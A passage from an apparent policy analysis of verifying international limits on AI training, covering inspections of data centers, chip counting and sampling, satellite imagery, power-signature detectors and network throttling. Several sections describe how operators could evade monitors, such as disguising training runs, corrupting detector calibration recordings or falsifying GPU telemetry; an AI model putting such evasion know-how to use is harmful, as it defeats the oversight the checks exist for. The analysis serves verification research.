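| Biological, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | Agreement without a verification protocol |
| AI (forecast) | Low | High | High | Dead zone |

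The first column supports the objection. Nuclear technology gets the same low score as biology and AI, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. According to this theory, states accepted inspections under the NPT because nuclear technology is isolated from other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. If a data center served banks, hospitals and an army at once, a rival's inspectors could expose the secrets of all of them.

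However, the scale rates technologies only high or low, so it can't show differences among those that score low. Inspectors can resolve ambiguity about an enrichment plant's purpose with a gas sample, but an AI hall has nothing comparable to sample. The scale also gives chemical and biological technology identical scores, yet the paper puts only biology in the dead zone. Something else must explain why the chemical weapons convention has inspectors and the biological weapons convention doesn't. One plausible reason is that chemical inspectors have more material to sample and count, though politics surely also played a part.

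The forecast for AI deserves some caution too. Vaynman and Volpe left enabling technologies and components such as microprocessors out of their data, partly because states have little reason to limit them, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also discuss limits on military AI, whereas a cap on very large training runs would apply to civilian and military developers alike. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from other work rather than military models from civilian ones, which is not obviously easier.

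Space rockets and nuclear missiles became easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, and it rejected the American inspections that a missile freeze would have required. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. The changes made verification easier, though nobody had made them for that purpose.

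### Conservation of material

The main reply to this objection is that records are only as reliable as the evidence inspectors can check them against. Inspectors can check nuclear records because the material doesn't vanish, so an inspector who doubts an entry can weigh the cylinder. This works even for reactors, which create plutonium, because physicists can calculate the amount created from the fuel and the energy it has produced.

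Computation leaves no such stock, and the closest equivalent is chip time. An inspector who has counted the chips can calculate how many hours they had available, but the operator's own computing records may be the only account of how it divided those hours.

The objection is therefore right that nuclear and chemical inspectors have always needed declarations and accounts, but its conclusion about data centers is wrong because inspectors there lack a physical quantity that would expose a false account. Even at Al Hakam, where inspectors had no material balance for the microbes, they could trace the nutrients used to grow them.

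### Iran since June 2025

Conservation doesn't help inspectors who can't enter a facility. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next morning, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. By November 2026, inspectors had still not seen the plant. The agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had also withheld the design plans, so inspectors had neither access to the building nor plans to check it against (i24NEWS, *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant*,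 2026).

Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not into any site bombed in June 2025. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers council action unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any resolution. Iran's ambassador to the agency said the attacks had made safe access impossible, and its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

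The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60% is 440.9 kilograms and dates from June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In July 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, still had the general impression that the material was at the nuclear sites and said the agency knew where it was, according to Xinhua's *国际原子能机构：尚未获准进入伊朗核设施* (2026). By November he was saying the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *غروسي* (2026).

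The uranium still exists, though, wherever it is. If Iran readmits the inspectors, they can weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and see how far the total falls short of 440.9 kilograms. Damaged cylinders and collapsed tunnels may make the result less exact than usual.

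## What an inspector can verify by visiting a data center today

Accelerators are physical objects, so inspectors can count them much as they count uranium cylinders. Some researchers therefore want AI agreements to limit how many accelerators anyone may have or where owners may keep them, rather than what owners use them for. Inspectors enforcing such a rule would not have to judge a data center's purpose, because a data center with too many accelerators would break the rule even if its owner used them only to forecast the weather.

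Governments have made agreements like this before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships, and a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both and contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI much smarter than humans. Inspectors could likewise check the redesign of Iran's reactor at Arak without knowing what Iran intended.

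Chips are easier to limit than software because new chips have to come from a factory, and few factories can make advanced ones. Scher and colleagues estimate the market share of Taiwan's TSMC at around 90%.

A cap would also leave fewer chips to misuse if an agreement collapsed. The researcher Tom Davidson raised this point about Plan A, a 2026 proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI. Plan A would let the world's stock of chips keep growing while restricting some research done on them. Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect them once the restrictions ended. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that a version that limits computing power would reduce this danger and be easier to enforce.

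The main drawback of a cap is that it would also limit lawful services, which need the same chips. Rules that only require owners to register their chips and keep them in known places would be much less of a burden. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30% a year anyway.

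### Two plans for inspections

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed what inspectors might check in a data center. Inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, confirm that the owner used only approved models, add up the chips' speeds and look for signs of tampering. They would also read activity logs and training records, which would be unnecessary if an agreement limited only quantity. One precedent was New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026. It allowed 18 inspections a year, at which inspectors counted specific things such as the warheads on a missile.

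Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide hardware or falsify logs, and that governments may find inspections too intrusive. They propose combining several methods, so that one makes up for another's weaknesses, and giving inspectors only enough access to rule out a forbidden training run. Combining methods probably works better against hidden hardware than against falsified logs. Customs records, for example, might show that a company imported extra chips, but not how it used them.

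The 2025 draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, listing their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

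Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the threshold partly because a group that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors could therefore mostly ignore what smaller groups were computing and check the number of chips instead. For larger groups, the draft still requires continuous checks on how the owner uses the chips.

Scher and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that there is little point in hunting for old chips when new ones will soon outnumber them. They reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Another is that a country could quit the treaty and start training almost at once, because its chips would still exist. They concede that destroying the chips might delay such a country by a decade or more, but they want people to keep the benefits of existing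 AI, and they hope strong verification and enforcement would be enough.

Better algorithms are a harder problem for any limit on quantity. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. The draft would therefore also restrict AI research, which inspectors cannot check by counting chips.

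### Counting chips and reading serial numbers

Suppose inspectors visit a hall declared to contain 100,000 GPUs. At 72 per rack, these would fill about 1,400 racks, which a small team could count in a few hours. But to learn what the racks contain, the inspectors need to open some of them and test the chips. They could ask the operator to run a standard calculation that takes a known time on the declared model, so that a slower chip or an empty case would fail to return the result on time.

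A count of the chips is accurate on the day of the visit. Moving a few servers takes hours, but emptying a large hall probably takes weeks, so a recent count is still a good guide to how many chips the hall holds. The count cannot show what the chips compute when the inspectors are away, or how many chips the owner has elsewhere.

Inspectors can use serial numbers to match each chip to the manufacturer's sales records and to records from earlier visits, including visits to the owner's other sites. If the same number turns up at two sites, either at least one site's declaration is wrong or someone has moved the chip. A number read electronically from a working chip is better evidence than one on a label. Serial numbers don't change when an operator loads new software, so inspectors can use them to track who owns a chip but not what it is running.

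### Checking a random sample

Inspectors don't have to test all 100,000 chips. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing or wrong, the probability that n random checks find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With 300 checks, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching a 1% shortfall (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). They would need only about 29 checks for the same chance of catching a 10% shortfall, but about 3,000 for a 0.1% shortfall. The size of the hall hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. At five minutes each, 300 checks would take 25 hours of work, which a team could finish in a day.

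The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, at random, after the operator has submitted the inventory. They also have to spread their checks across the hall. Suppose they tested all 72 chips in each of five racks, or 360 chips in total. If the missing chips came from whole racks, this would be equivalent to only five checks, with about a 5% chance of detecting a 1% shortfall. The formula also assumes that every check is reliable. If inspectors recognize a wrong chip only half the time, they need about twice as many checks.

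To find chips that the operator left off the inventory, inspectors have to pick random places in the building and check whether the equipment there is listed. Sampling from the inventory can't reveal those chips.

### Power, cooling and cables

A building's power and cooling equipment limits how many chips can run in it. If the cooling system can remove 60 megawatts of heat, the hall can run at most 500 of the 120-kilowatt racks at full power, or 36,000 GPUs. Inspectors can read the ratings on transformers and chillers and compare them with the design documents. The limit usually holds for months, because large electrical equipment takes time to order and install. Inspectors can learn little from it about how much of the capacity the owner uses, and newer chips may do more computing with the same power.

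Inspectors can follow the cables to learn which racks can exchange data and how fast. They could confirm, for example, that no cable connects two halls that the owner declared separate. But a technician could add a cable soon after the inspectors leave, and the operator can reroute data through existing cables using only software. Inspectors also can't tell what data passes through a cable by looking at it, although they could attach recording devices.

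Even systems that depend on such devices need people to visit. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites because someone has to confirm that the monitoring equipment is wired correctly.

### Hidden rooms and seals

To look for hidden rooms, inspectors can measure the building inside and out, compare it with the plans, and follow every large power line and coolant pipe to its end. They can also compare the power entering the site with the power that the declared equipment uses. If 50 megawatts go in and the inspectors can account for only 45, the other 5 could supply about 3,000 GPUs. The operator would have to explain the gap, which may have an innocent cause such as inefficient cooling.

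A thorough search can give inspectors good confidence that a building has no large secret hall. That conclusion should hold until someone does more construction, although the operator could install servers within days in an empty storeroom that already has power and cooling. The search can't rule out a secret hall in another building.

An intact seal on a rack door, like one on a uranium cylinder, is good evidence that nobody has opened the door since the last visit. But inspectors have to return to check the seal, or use one that reports remotely. Busy data centers also need frequent repairs, so technicians would often have a legitimate reason to break a seal. The working paper therefore doesn't rely on tamper-evident seals as the only defense. Even with its seal intact, a rack can switch from inference to training, because operators can load new software over the network.

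### Machines that are switched off

Seals work much better on machines that have no power. A chip without electricity can't train anything, whatever software its owner has installed. Inspectors can disconnect the power cables, seal the connectors, and use cameras and meters to check that nobody reconnects them. They should do this at the racks and not only at the grid connection, since most data centers have backup generators.

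Shutdown is the only state in which an inspector can be confident about what the hardware is doing without trusting the operator's records, and that confidence lasts only while monitoring continues. An operator could restart an idle hall in minutes, and reconnecting a sealed one might take hours or days, but inspectors with working cameras would notice. They still wouldn't know what the chips had done before the shutdown or whether the owner was running others elsewhere.

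Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how an owner is using its chips, the owner must turn them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so shutting down 100,000 of them would idle roughly $3 billion of equipment. Shutdown is probably more practical for part of a site, or as a temporary pause, than as a permanent rule for every data center.

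### The most a hall could have trained

For a hall that stays on, inspectors can at least estimate the largest training run that was possible between visits. With 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 40% utilization for 90 days, the total is

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

In those 90 days, the operator could have used the hall for three training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or may have used it the whole time to answer customers' questions. The calculation shows what the operator could have done and is not evidence that any training took place.

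The 40% figure is also an assumption about normal practice, not a physical limit. Epoch AI rates an H100 at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs now use. At that speed and full utilization, the same hall could perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, five times as many. Real training runs don't reach full utilization, but inspectors who want a safe upper limit should use the higher number.

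This calculation is most useful for small sites. On the original assumptions, a site would need about 32,000 chips to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors could rule out such a run at a 5,000-chip site by counting the chips. But about 320 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same time, and the 100,000-chip hall could reach it in seven hours. A cap on the number of chips may or may not be able to replace judgments about purpose, depending on how much training the agreement allows. If the limit is as low as the draft's, a cap strict enough to enforce it without those judgments would close nearly every large AI data center. Inspectors would also have to consider all of an owner's sites together, since several can contribute to one run.

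### What satellite images add

Satellite images can show inspectors where to go and what to question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with their owners' statements and permits. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the builder reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though the builder may have meant something else by the phrase.

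The other site is the Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the AI company xAI. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, although the company had permission for only 15. A satellite image in October showed 12. Observers could check compliance with the limit by counting turbines, without knowing what the computers inside were doing.

Analysts can also estimate the number of chips from above. Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside a building and measures their fans, then uses data on hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this it calculates the power available to the computers, and then

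number of chips = computer power / (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the other equipment in the servers and the network. A data center with 100 megawatts for computers, 1,000 watts per chip and an overhead of 1.74 would hold about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means roughly 41,000 to 80,000 chips, before any uncertainty about which chips the owner bought. An inspector inside the building could get a much more accurate number by counting.

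Mistakes can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Even for sites it has analyzed well, it often doesn't know who uses the chips.

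The Federation's study found that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished data center. Images from before the roof went on may show the hall's layout, which inspectors could compare with the rooms they are shown. But according to the study, analysts may fail to recognize even a large data center if they don't already know where to look, and smaller ones can occupy ordinary buildings.

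### Inspections of exported servers

Officers from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already visit foreign buyers of export-controlled equipment, including AI servers, to check that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as intended. They rate each check favorable, unfavorable or unverified. An unverified rating means they couldn't get in or couldn't find the buyer or the goods. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. These figures cover all kinds of controlled goods.

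The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found serious weaknesses in this work. In fiscal year 2024, the bureau selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment. Of the 642 checks it had approved over five years, 23 never took place, and managers learned this only from the auditors.

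Checking a small share of exports can still detect diversion. If 1% of shipments were going to the wrong place, 174 random checks would have an 83% chance of finding at least one, and the bureau tries to pick the riskiest shipments. But finding one diverted shipment doesn't show where the others went, while a single missing chip in a declared data center would give inspectors a reason to count every chip in the hall.

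In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The indictment also alleges that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's auditors and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI Tech to China* (2026) reported that prosecutors announced a separate case days later, involving chips allegedly bound for China through Thailand.

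### How many existing chips inspectors could find

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so outsiders don't know the number to within a factor of five. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent estimates of the country's total both came to about 2.8 million, but claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

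Governments could do better with access to company records. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, thinks the United States and China could together trace 98.5% of existing chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This forecast assumes that both governments cooperate, and nobody has tested it. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace, since the sales records may name a false buyer.

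Even accounting for 98.5% of the chips would leave a lot of computing power missing. If China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, the other 1.5% would equal 42,000 H100s. Running together at 40% utilization, they could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about ten weeks. Alexander reports that the group still expects such a secret project to take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its owner would also have trouble hiding the chips in one place. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000.

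## Whether power measurements can tell training from other work

Counting chips shows how much computing a hall could do, but the electricity those chips use changes from moment to moment with the job they are running. If training changes it in a recognizable way, then training has a physical signature. Inspectors would need a sensor in place while the job was running, because they couldn't see the signature on a walk through the building or collect it later, as they can with uranium particles.

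### Synchronized steps and scattered requests

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they work in synchronized steps. Each GPU runs its share of the examples forward and backward through the model, drawing close to its maximum power. Then the GPUs combine their gradients over the network, and most of their arithmetic circuits are idle until the exchange finishes. No GPU can start the next step until all of them have completed the current one, so the whole hall's power draw rises and falls with each step, often about once a second. It also drops when the software pauses to save a checkpoint.

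Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 GPUs in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Power swung from near the GPUs' rated maximum during computation to near idle during communication, and most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. One job can use more than 100,000 GPUs, so they estimated that swings could reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for such racks, reports that the drop from computation to communication is about 80% for an H100 and happens almost instantly. For 100,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each, that would be 56 megawatts.

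The engineers were trying to protect the power grid, not to help inspectors. Power swings at these frequencies can set off vibrations in turbines and long transmission lines. In 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused grid oscillations with a swing of about 200 megawatts, and a large training job could exceed that. The signature is well established because engineers studied it to prevent this kind of disturbance.

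Inference has no such common rhythm, because users send requests of different lengths at different times. A GPU first reads the prompt, which takes a short burst of high power. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes less power because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models a facility's demand by adding up these states across many servers, and the total depends on how far the states coincide. If each of N GPUs swings by a watts, the combined swing is roughly

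N × a when they move together, and √N × a when they move independently

For 10,000 GPUs, the first is 100 times the second.

Inference on a single server can produce regular cycles and large swings in power use, as training does. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference, on at most four GPUs at a time. When a fixed number of inference requests started together, they finished at about the same time, and power use developed a regular cycle. Sparse or bursty requests also produced large swings. The claim in the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training is therefore too simple for a single server, though it is probably right for a large hall with many independent users. A detector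 that flagged every swing or regular pulse would wrongly flag many operators who were only running inference.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Data center owners are already working to remove the swings. Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three methods: running filler computations during the pauses, setting a minimum power level in the GPU itself, and storing energy in the rack. In one simulation, setting the minimum at 90% of the GPU's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software eliminated the training pulses on a cluster spread across a region. The *EasyRider* power supply spreads a sudden change in power over thirty seconds or more.

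An operator could therefore erase the signature at the grid connection without meaning to deceive anyone, perhaps because the power company insisted on it. This means a steady load at the grid connection is not evidence against training. If batteries do the smoothing, inspectors can put their meter between the batteries and the chips. If the smoothing happens inside the GPU, any outside meter measures power already partly smoothed.

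### One meter for a whole site

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what inspectors could learn from a single meter on a site's power supply. The method searches for a pulse that repeats between about 0.3 and 1.7 times a second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, using a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would cancel out a one-second cycle.

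In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not disguised, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. It also detected most disguised training. With the most effective disguise, it missed 13% of runs after a day of monitoring, and longer monitoring would have caught almost none of those. In a small training test, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

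Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of their power data. They based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real facility. They also state that the method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other jobs with a similar schedule could trigger it.

### Sensors on individual GPUs

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 GPU while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They trained software on labeled examples, and it then sorted five-second recordings of unfamiliar models into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The most useful clue was a brief dip in power when the training program updates the weights, which happens because this step depends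 mainly on memory speed. Inference does not produce this kind of dip.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using readings from the GPU's built-in sensors, such as power, temperature and memory use. They tested nine types of GPU, in servers with up to eight, and their detector worked even on types it had not learned from. This is the best evidence that the signature of training is not specific to one chip. But the operator's own software reports those readings and could falsify them, so the result only holds if the sensors are protected from tampering.

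Both detectors did worse against some unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest cases, so a detector that learns from examples of cheating may fail when someone cheats in a new way.

### Kimpson's test of declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that learns to recognize the operator's declared workloads rather than training in general. It flags everything else.

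Kimpson measured the current drawn by one H200 GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop around the supply cable that senses the cable's changing magnetic field. The recordings cover 23.4 hours and 62 runs, including idling, inference, ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and computing unrelated to AI. All the AI runs used a small model with 168 million weights.

The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 measures of how the current varied, ignoring the current's overall size. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits data at random and gives high scores to points that take few splits to separate from the rest. It was trained only on windows of declared idling and inference. The threshold was the score that 5% of windows from a second set of declared recordings exceeded. For continuous monitoring, the software examined a new,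 overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, disguised or not. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

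These results are excellent for a detector that had been given no examples of training runs. But declared and undeclared work had close scores, which overlapped slightly at the start of inference runs. The test day also included only one of the five disguises, and none of the five was adapted to the detector.

An alarm shows that the GPU did something undeclared, but not whether it trained a model. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

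### A false recording at the start

The method depends on the first recordings being complete and free of manipulation by the operator, who controls the GPU while inspectors make them. If inspectors forget to record a type of declared work, they will probably find out. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU idled.

A corrupted recording is more dangerous because nothing seems wrong. If the operator trains a model while inspectors think they are recording inference, the detector either learns to treat training as normal or ends up with a threshold too high to catch it. It then raises no alarm during declared work, as it should, but also none during hidden training. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, and the monitor then missed every window of one disguised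 run.

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can detect a false drawing by comparing it with the pipes. In a data center, they would have to supervise the recording of power measurements closely enough to know what the GPU was running, which is what the sensor was supposed to help them find out. They could do this once, under strict conditions, and rely on the sensor afterward.

Kimpson recommends recording over several days, because a monitor calibrated on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of inference on other days. Inspectors should also run known training from time to time to check that the monitor detects it. These test runs must resemble the disguised work that inspectors are worried about, because the monitor with the corrupted threshold still detected more than 99% of ordinary training.

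### From one GPU to a hall

The number of false alarms grows with the number of sensors. With N sensors and r false alarms per sensor per hour, a site has

alarms per day = 24 × N × r

Suppose a hall has 100,000 GPUs, all doing declared work, and each has a sensor that gives false alarms at Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours. Inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. For them to get only one a day, each sensor would have to average 274 years between false alarms.

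Even the 270,000 figure is uncertain, because the single alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. Kimpson monitored declared inference for only about 28 minutes on the test day. There were no alarms, but a test that short can't rule out as many as 6.3 an hour, or about 15 million a day across the hall.

A large training run needs thousands of GPUs for weeks, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many GPUs were in alarm together. If false alarms occurred at random and each lasted ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 GPUs would be in alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 5,000 would be obvious. But false alarms may not be random. If the operator installed new inference software overnight, every GPU using it might stop matching the recordings at once.

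For Kimpson's result to carry over to such a hall, several other things would have to be true:

- The recordings would have to work for many GPUs, or inspectors would have to make separate ones for each. Kimpson tested one GPU, and did not test a single sensor on several.
- They would have to cover everything the operator declares. A cloud company may serve hundreds of models and replace them often, whereas Kimpson declared one model.
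- The sensor would need somewhere to go. Kimpson's GPU was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but many data center GPUs share a circuit board and have no separate cable.

Detectors trained elsewhere may not reliably tell training from other work. When Kimpson applied two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings, one classified all the prompt reading as training, and the other missed a disguised training run entirely.

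With mixed jobs, an agreement that bans only large runs also requires inspectors to know how much training took place, and total energy use is a poor guide to this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an A100 GPU could do without using more energy than its declared work might plausibly need. The energy per operation varies so much with the number format and the data that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and had other information about the chip, the limit would fall to 5.9%.

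In reinforcement learning, a site that only generates attempts for the model to learn from is running inference. Even a perfect detector could therefore classify the site correctly without revealing that it is contributing to training. Kimpson's recordings did not include reinforcement learning.

Training may also become less synchronized, a change Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore because it would put less strain on the grid. If less synchronized methods become common, a site-wide meter will pick up a weaker rhythm, although sensors on individual GPUs might still detect the weight updates.

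### The UN advisory brief

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, gives a more optimistic assessment. It lists how computing is divided between training and inference among the things "possible to verify today or in the near future".

That is reasonable if the operator cooperates. The brief's methods include audits by people with some access to the company and some trust in it, and these auditors could already compare schedulers' logs with power records. The 2026 experiments suggest that the board was right to expect technical progress, but they don't yet show that inspectors could verify the division in a large hall whose owner wanted to mislead them. According to the brief, verification between rivals would need more secure hardware and software, and a tamper-detecting power meter could not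 show whether internal information about the computation was accurate.

### What a sensor adds to a visit

A sensor's main advantage is that it keeps recording after the inspectors leave, as cameras do in a nuclear plant. If the method works at scale, the recordings could show returning inspectors when each group of machines did something other than its declared work, so they could ask about specific racks and times.

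Inspectors would still not know which model the machines had trained or served. Researchers have recovered parts of a model's design from a chip's emissions, but the detectors described here only sort work into broad types. Inspectors also could not tell from the current who ordered a job or what the model was for. Two customers who train the same model on different data could produce almost the same recording, so inspectors would have to look for the difference in the operator's files.

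## Whether changing the hardware can rule out large-scale training

Some researchers propose rebuilding a data center hall's network so that its racks can serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together, rather than using a power sensor to try to detect training from outside. This would give the hall a physical signature it now lacks, because inspectors could see that the fast cables between racks were gone.

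### Why training needs fast links between racks

Racks that train one model together have to combine their gradients at every step, and a gradient has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, these exchanges are so large that, without careful design, communication limits the speed of training more than computation does. A rack that serves users only receives and returns text, and it doesn't need data from other racks.

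Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared how much data a group of 128 H100 GPUs would send and receive when training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and when serving it to users. In training, the group would compute for about 6.2 seconds and then have to send and receive about 812 gigabytes, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When serving users, it would read at most 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

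A slow link would therefore barely affect serving but cripple ordinary training. Take a model with a trillion weights, store each gradient number in one byte, and send the update through a link that carries 10 megabytes a second:

10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>5</sup> seconds ≈ 28 hours

If a training step takes ten seconds, the rack could have computed 10,000 steps while it waited to finish one.

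The fast links are easy to identify because, in the rack systems NVIDIA documents, the back-end network uses InfiniBand and the front-end network uses Ethernet. An owner could remove the InfiniBand cables and keep the separate links that join the 72 GPUs inside each rack. But a single 400-gigabit-per-second link on the front-end network could still carry the trillion-byte update in 20 seconds, so the owner would have to limit that network too.

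### From fixed sets to slow links

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed an early version in 2024. They were looking for technical ways to exempt some advanced chips from American export controls, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. In their "fixed set", the manufacturer would build a small number of chips to communicate quickly with one another but not with any others.

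Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips that companies already own. Their version uses network equipment with a physical switch that gives each group of chips either a normal connection or a very slow one of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera, without seeing any code, weights or data.

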